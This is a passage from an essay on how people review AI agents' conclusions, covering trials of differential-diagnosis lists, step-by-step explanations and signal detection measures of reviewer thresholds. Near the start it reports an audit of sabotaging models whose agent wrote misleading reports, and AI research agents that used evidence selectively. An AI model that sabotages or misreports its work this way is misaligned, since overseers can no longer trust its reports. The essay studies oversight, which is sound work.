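None of these experiments tests this directly. Skitka's students could see accurate gauges throughout. The doctors in both of Qazi's trials and in Everett's had written cases, and the people in the meal experiment could see the whole plate. Warren's documents came from an existing dataset, so the AI fact-checker hadn't selected them. In each experiment, people could have caught the AI's error by looking carefully at the information they already had.

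The closest case is Samuel Bowman's audit of the sabotaging models, in which an AI agent produced every transcript he read. He could tell that the agent's report was misleading because the transcripts contained evidence of the sabotage. If the agent had never held the conversations in which the sabotage appeared, reading the transcripts would not have helped.

Queen and colleagues cite analyses of traces that found AI research systems using evidence selectively, drawing conclusions that no experiment supported, and failing to revise their beliefs after contradictory results. So agents sometimes present a one-sided case. No one has measured how much this misleads reviewers beyond the effect of the conclusion itself.

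An experiment could measure how an agent's conclusion affects the engineers who check it by varying the conclusion and the evidence separately. Engineers would diagnose past outages from either the complete logs or only the items an agent had retrieved before it settled on a conclusion too early. Half of each group would also see the agent's conclusion. If engineers given only the agent's items misdiagnosed outages even without seeing its conclusion, hiding the conclusion would not be enough to prevent these errors. The outages should include some that the agent diagnosed correctly, to show whether engineers also reject correct conclusions.

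The engineers should also be able to request further checks. Researchers would learn more from whether the engineers ask for the database query than from whether they approve the report, because an engineer can feel uneasy about a diagnosis without knowing what to look at next. Some engineers could then receive a list of other possible causes, to see whether it prompts them to request the query or just gives them more to read.

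## Do alternatives help or overload the reviewer?

Alternatives help a reviewer when they include the right answer, especially if she sees them before anyone has settled on a conclusion. They do little good and may do harm if the right answer is missing or if they only follow a confident first choice. In trials of computer-generated lists, reading the list added less than a minute per case on average. But the gains are also small, so the extra reading can add up to a lot of time for each error avoided.

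### Three ways to present a diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the engineer's position. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their own answers.

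Some radiologists worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes uncorrected, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice was right | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 cases | 16 of 20 cases |
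| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

The table gives ranges because the researchers separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over using no AI.

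When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, radiologists counted as following it if they gave the diagnosis it ranked first. By that measure, they followed wrong advice most often when it came with alternatives. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the lists, and in three of those seven the correct diagnosis was second. Radiologists followed the wrong first choice so often that at least some of them must have passed over a correct diagnosis ranked second.

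Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options makes a radiologist feel that nothing else is possible. They cite research finding that fault trees, diagrams that branch a failure into its possible causes, seem more complete when they have more branches. A single line of reasoning leaves the radiologist free to notice a faulty step and consider another possibility.

However, GPT-4 wrote new advice for each format, and its diagnoses changed along with the format. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye, had a painful mass around an eye that had been blind for years and further masses in her liver. The step-by-step version named the melanoma. The list offered metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, so even a radiologist who weighed all five carefully would not have found melanoma among them.

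The step-by-step advice led with the right diagnosis in three more of the 20 cases than the list did. That difference of 15 percentage points is larger than the 9.7-point gap in accuracy between the two groups of radiologists.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways and got different results. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. The researchers then compared the formats using only cases where all three were right or all three were wrong. On these, radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis, against 78% without AI. This comparison is fairer because the advice was equally good in every group. However, scores this high suggest that mostly easy cases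 remained, and a list of alternatives matters most on hard ones.

The rate of following wrong advice has a similar weakness. Each format was wrong on a different number of cases, and radiologists may have given some of the list's wrong first choices anyway. We can be fairly confident that the list failed to protect radiologists from a wrong first choice, but less certain that it made them more likely to accept one.

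This list was also an implicit recommendation. In the case of the woman with melanoma, GPT-4 labelled its first diagnosis "Best Fit" and its last "Least Likely", and explained why each of the other four was improbable. The checkout agent could similarly rank the database lock third and add that the memory graphs point to a leak. The engineer would then see the alternative together with a reason to ignore it.

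Step-by-step reasoning isn't a safe replacement for alternatives. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations on 85 healthcare practitioners and found that written ones increased over-reliance on the AI. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a news report on a chest imaging study from August 2026, describes a similar effect. Good explanations led readers to accept more correct advice but could also lead them to rely too much on wrong advice, though expertise gave some protection.

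LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the radiology researchers work, concluded more broadly that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence". The experiment doesn't support this well, because radiologists followed a wrong single diagnosis about as rarely as one presented with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's lists included explanations.

### Lists that arrive early

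Other trials found clear benefits from lists. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking questions over the internet. In every case, a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms. For instance, a child with asthma might seem to have bronchitis.

One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% with no list. Only the early list was significantly better than none. This result fits the idea that people find it hard to reconsider once they have settled on an answer, but the uncertainty ranges for the early and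 late lists overlap, so the trial doesn't prove that timing made the difference.

These lists averaged 17 diagnoses, compared with GPT-4's five. They appeared in random order and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The correct diagnosis was always on the list, but the doctors had to judge for themselves which ones were likely. The lists didn't detectably change how many questions the doctors asked or how long they took.

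The engineer is still undecided after the agent has settled on a conclusion, so a report could first list the causes that remain possible and the checks that bear on each, and then name the agent's choice.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) reports a later, more realistic simulation in which 34 family doctors saw actors playing patients. As soon as the doctor entered the reason for the visit, the software showed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses, grouped by how common they were, and reordered them as the doctor recorded symptoms. Accuracy rose from 49.5% without the software to 58.3% with it. The doctors always used the software in their second session, so practice could have helped, but the researchers found no sign of improvement from one patient to the next within either session.

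*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis. Twenty doctors worked through 302 difficult published cases. For each case, a doctor wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided and then revised it, either with search engines and reference works alone or with those tools and AMIE.

| | Search only | With AMIE |
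|---|---|---|
| Lists that gained the right diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Lists that lost the right diagnosis | 12 | 11 |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the final list | 44.5% | 51.8% |
| Right diagnosis first on the final list | 24.3% | 25.2% |

AMIE added the right diagnosis to far more of the doctors' lists than it removed it from, but the doctors were hardly more likely to put it first. The Irish students who reflected on their diagnoses had the same difficulty, thinking of the right answer without choosing it. The lists with AMIE also started about five percentage points lower, so they had more room to improve.

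A diagnosis listed fifth can still help a patient if the doctor orders a test for it. The doctors in this trial couldn't order tests, so the trial can't show how often that would happen. It may understate how much alternatives help an engineer who can run a query as soon as she sees "lock" on a list of possible causes.

### When the right answer is missing

No agent's list of possible causes will always contain the true one. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 22 physicians in Japan read 16 histories that an AI system had taken from real patients. Half of the physicians also saw the system's list of ten diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight.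 Physicians could write down up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

Overall, the list made almost no difference. Physicians' diagnoses were correct 57.4% of the time with it and 56.3% without it. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) then analysed how many of the physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*. The table combines results from the two papers.

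| | Right diagnosis on the AI's list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, physicians with the list | 84% | 31% |
| Correct, physicians without it | 73% | 39% |
| Diagnoses that matched the AI's, with the list | 84% | 56% |
| Diagnoses that matched the AI's, without it | 71% | 40% |

The AI's list seems to have made physicians more accurate when it included the correct diagnosis and less accurate when it didn't, although neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians adopted diagnoses from the list at about the same rate in both kinds of case. Matches with the list rose by 13 percentage points in one and 16 in the other, and both increases were significant.

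Interns borrowed the most from the AI's list. With the list, 79% of their diagnoses matched the AI's, compared with 53% without it. For fully trained physicians, the figures were 64% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the more experienced physicians said they formed their own diagnoses before looking at the list, while most interns looked at it soon after reading the case.

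These results imply a minimum quality for a list. If it contains the right diagnosis with probability *q*, the average change in accuracy is

11.4 × *q* − 7.9 × (1 − *q*)

percentage points, which is positive only when *q* is above about 0.41. The matching figure for the printed checklist in Berlin was about 0.19. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, report that the same AI system listed the right diagnosis for 45% of 381 patients who later went into hospital. At that rate, its list would raise accuracy by less than one point. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 22 physicians, but it shows how a list can be right nearly half the time and still be almost useless.

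A better model would easily meet this standard on familiar problems, but an agent that never considered the lock while investigating may also leave it off the list.

### How much evidence does the reviewer demand?

A reviewer may let errors through because she can't tell right conclusions from wrong ones, or because she accepts conclusions on too little evidence. Accuracy scores mix these two problems together. Signal detection theory separates them by using two rates: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of right conclusions she accepts, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of wrong conclusions she accepts. From these it calculates her sensitivity, *d*′, and her decision criterion, *c*:

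*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. Higher sensitivity means the reviewer is better at telling right from wrong. The criterion is how much evidence she requires before saying yes. A value of zero means she leans neither way, a positive value means she is cautious, and a negative value means she says yes easily.

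Suppose Ana and Ben review the same agent:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong conclusions accepted | 20% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.45 |
| Correct decisions if the agent is right half the time | 80% | 77.5% |
| Correct decisions if the agent is right 90% of the time | 80% | 87.5% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling right conclusions from wrong ones, but Ben needs less evidence to accept a conclusion. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, Ben makes more correct decisions than Ana but also lets through 3.5 wrong conclusions per 100 cases, compared with her 2. Which reviewer is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless investigation.

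The same measures show how readily physicians believe that a list is complete. Sakamoto and colleagues asked ten physicians whether the right diagnosis was among the AI's ten suggestions. The physicians said yes in 87 of 100 judgements when it was, and in 64 of 100 when it wasn't. This gives a sensitivity of only 0.77 and a criterion of −0.74, so they were poor at telling complete lists from incomplete ones and strongly inclined to call a list complete. Being asked the question didn't make their diagnoses more accurate. They were right 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for ten physicians who saw the lists but not the question, a difference that could be chance.

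### Recommendations and the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to compare five ways of supporting a decision. They asked 290 people in the UK whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. GPT-4 provided the AI's help, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without.

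| Support | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. All three kinds of recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying a theme was present. The shift was about the same when people could explore alternatives as when they saw only a recommendation, and it was largest with explanations. People who knew more about the puzzles were more sensitive, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible as novices, although all their participants were lay people recruited online.

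The lower threshold wasn't necessarily a change for the worse, though Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". People were very cautious without AI, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, and even the largest shift left them at 0.82. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 would find 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly report 5% of those that aren't. At 0.82, they would find 37% and wrongly report 9%. If half the puzzles contained the theme, their accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. The same shift would harm a reviewer who is already too ready to say yes.

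Some of the shift may also come from participants copying the AI's answers. If GPT-4 said yes more often than these cautious participants did, anyone who copied a few of its answers would seem to need less evidence, even if they judged the other puzzles as before.

### Support without a recommendation

Tim Miller has argued since 2023 for what he calls hypothesis-driven support. He starts from the premise that a person who receives a recommendation has two questions to answer. An engineer who receives a report diagnosing a memory leak, for example, has to decide whether the problem is a memory leak and whether to trust the report. Miller worries that she will confuse the two questions, so that a convincing report leads her to demand less evidence of the leak itself.

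Benk and Miller give the example of two forensic analysts who identify the same suspect. Laura's system proposes a match, highlights the evidence and gives a high confidence score, and she agrees with it. Sergio's system proposes no match but lets him explore ambiguities and other interpretations of the data. Both analysts are right in this case, but over many cases Sergio's mistakes will mainly reflect his own standard of evidence, while Laura's will also depend on what her system recommends.

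For the checkout failure, such a tool would leave out the agent's conclusion and let the engineer select "memory leak" or "database lock" to see the evidence for and against it. Under "database lock", she would see that the rising memory is consistent with a lock, but that nobody has queried the database. She would easily notice this gap, which the agent's report hid.

The experiment partly supports this idea. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people without AI, and their sensitivity improved more between practice and test than in any other group. But they ended up no more accurate, and they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, versus 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation. Withholding the conclusion also loses useful information when the agent is usually right. And the tool helps only if someone has thought of the lock, as with the intelligence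 analysts' table.

### Do alternatives overload people?

If alternatives overload reviewers, they should take longer, find the work harder, or do worse as the list grows. The evidence on time is the most direct:

| Study | What people received | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2017 | 16 to 22 diagnoses | 13.7 min | 14.4 min |
| Harada and colleagues | 10 diagnoses | 90 s | 103 s |
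| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE as well as search | 7.2 min | 7.3 min |
| Benk and Miller | Evidence to explore instead of a recommendation | 28.9 s | 48.5 s |

None of the first three differences is statistically significant, but there could still be a real slowdown. The uncertainty around the 2017 simulation allows for an extra 1.7 minutes per consultation, and Harada's physicians had a limit of two minutes per case, which left little room to slow down. Exploring the evidence was the only approach that clearly took longer, and it requires people to do more of the thinking themselves.

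Time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a tired reviewer may skim a list and finish early. Direct evidence on mental workload is scarce. Benk and Miller asked participants to rate their cognitive load but do not report the results. The 34 family doctors rated their software 4.6 out of 7 for usability, and the radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, but neither rating measures how hard people had to think.

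None of these trials randomly varied list length, but comparisons between them suggest that length isn't the main problem. Lists of about 17 alternatives helped family doctors, while a list of five did little for radiologists. The radiologists' list also had only slightly more words than the step-by-step reasoning, which worked much better.

Lists of two would have included the right diagnosis as often as GPT-4's lists of five, though. The right diagnosis came first in 13 cases, second in three more, and never lower. Asking for a fixed number of answers also encourages padding, as it did with the cloud agents that had to name three causes.

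In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model mathematically how many options an AI shopping assistant should show. A longer list is more likely to include something the shopper wants, but takes more effort to search. They assume that this effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two to four adds as much effort as going from eight to sixteen. The best length depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how much effort the search takes.

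A reviewer faces the same trade-off, but unlike the shopper in this model, she doesn't always pick the best option on the list. An engineer can read "database lock" and dismiss it, or abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong alternative. Each extra hypothesis adds to her reading time and gives her another chance to choose badly.

### What does each avoided error cost?

An invented example shows how these costs add up. Engineers review 100 of an agent's conclusions, and each report includes a list of alternatives. The list leads them to correct 6 wrong conclusions that they would otherwise have accepted. It also leads them to abandon 3 right ones. Reading and thinking about it takes 2 minutes per case. The cost of each net gain is

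(cases × extra minutes) / (rescued − spoiled) = (100 × 2) / (6 − 3) ≈ 67 minutes.

That time is worthwhile if a wrong conclusion would send a team to repair working code all night, but not if it would only mean restarting a program twice. The result is sensitive to small changes. If the list corrected 5 wrong conclusions but made 4 right ones wrong, each net correction would take 200 minutes.

Showing alternatives only in doubtful cases can lower the cost a great deal. The table compares ways of choosing 30 of the 100 cases:

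| Cases with alternatives | Rescued | Spoiled | Net gain | Extra time | Time per net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 200 min | 67 min |
| 30 chosen well | 5 | 1 | 4 | 60 min | 15 min |
| 30 chosen at random | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60 min | 67 min |
| 30 chosen badly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 min | no gain |

Showing the reviewer alternatives only for doubtful conclusions fixes more errors on balance than showing them every time, because it leaves most of the correct conclusions alone. This advantage comes entirely from identifying the doubtful cases, since choosing cases at random reduces review time and gains in the same proportion.

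The agent's own confidence is a poor way to find them, because an agent that has closed early is often overconfident, as the checkout agent was about the leak.

Leaving the choice to the reviewer may not work either, because people don't always know when they need help. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors could consult a diagnosis program called Isabel whenever they liked, but looked at its advice about 2% of the time.

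A more promising trigger for showing an alternative is a gap in the evidence. Software could look for known explanations that would produce the same findings, and show one only when the trace contains no check that would distinguish it from the agent's conclusion. For the failed checkout, the report would need one extra line to explain that a database lock would also raise memory use and that the agent hadn't looked for one, with a button to run the query. The engineer could read that in seconds. The query would also give her new evidence, so she would be less likely to drop a correct diagnosis just because an alternative sounded plausible.
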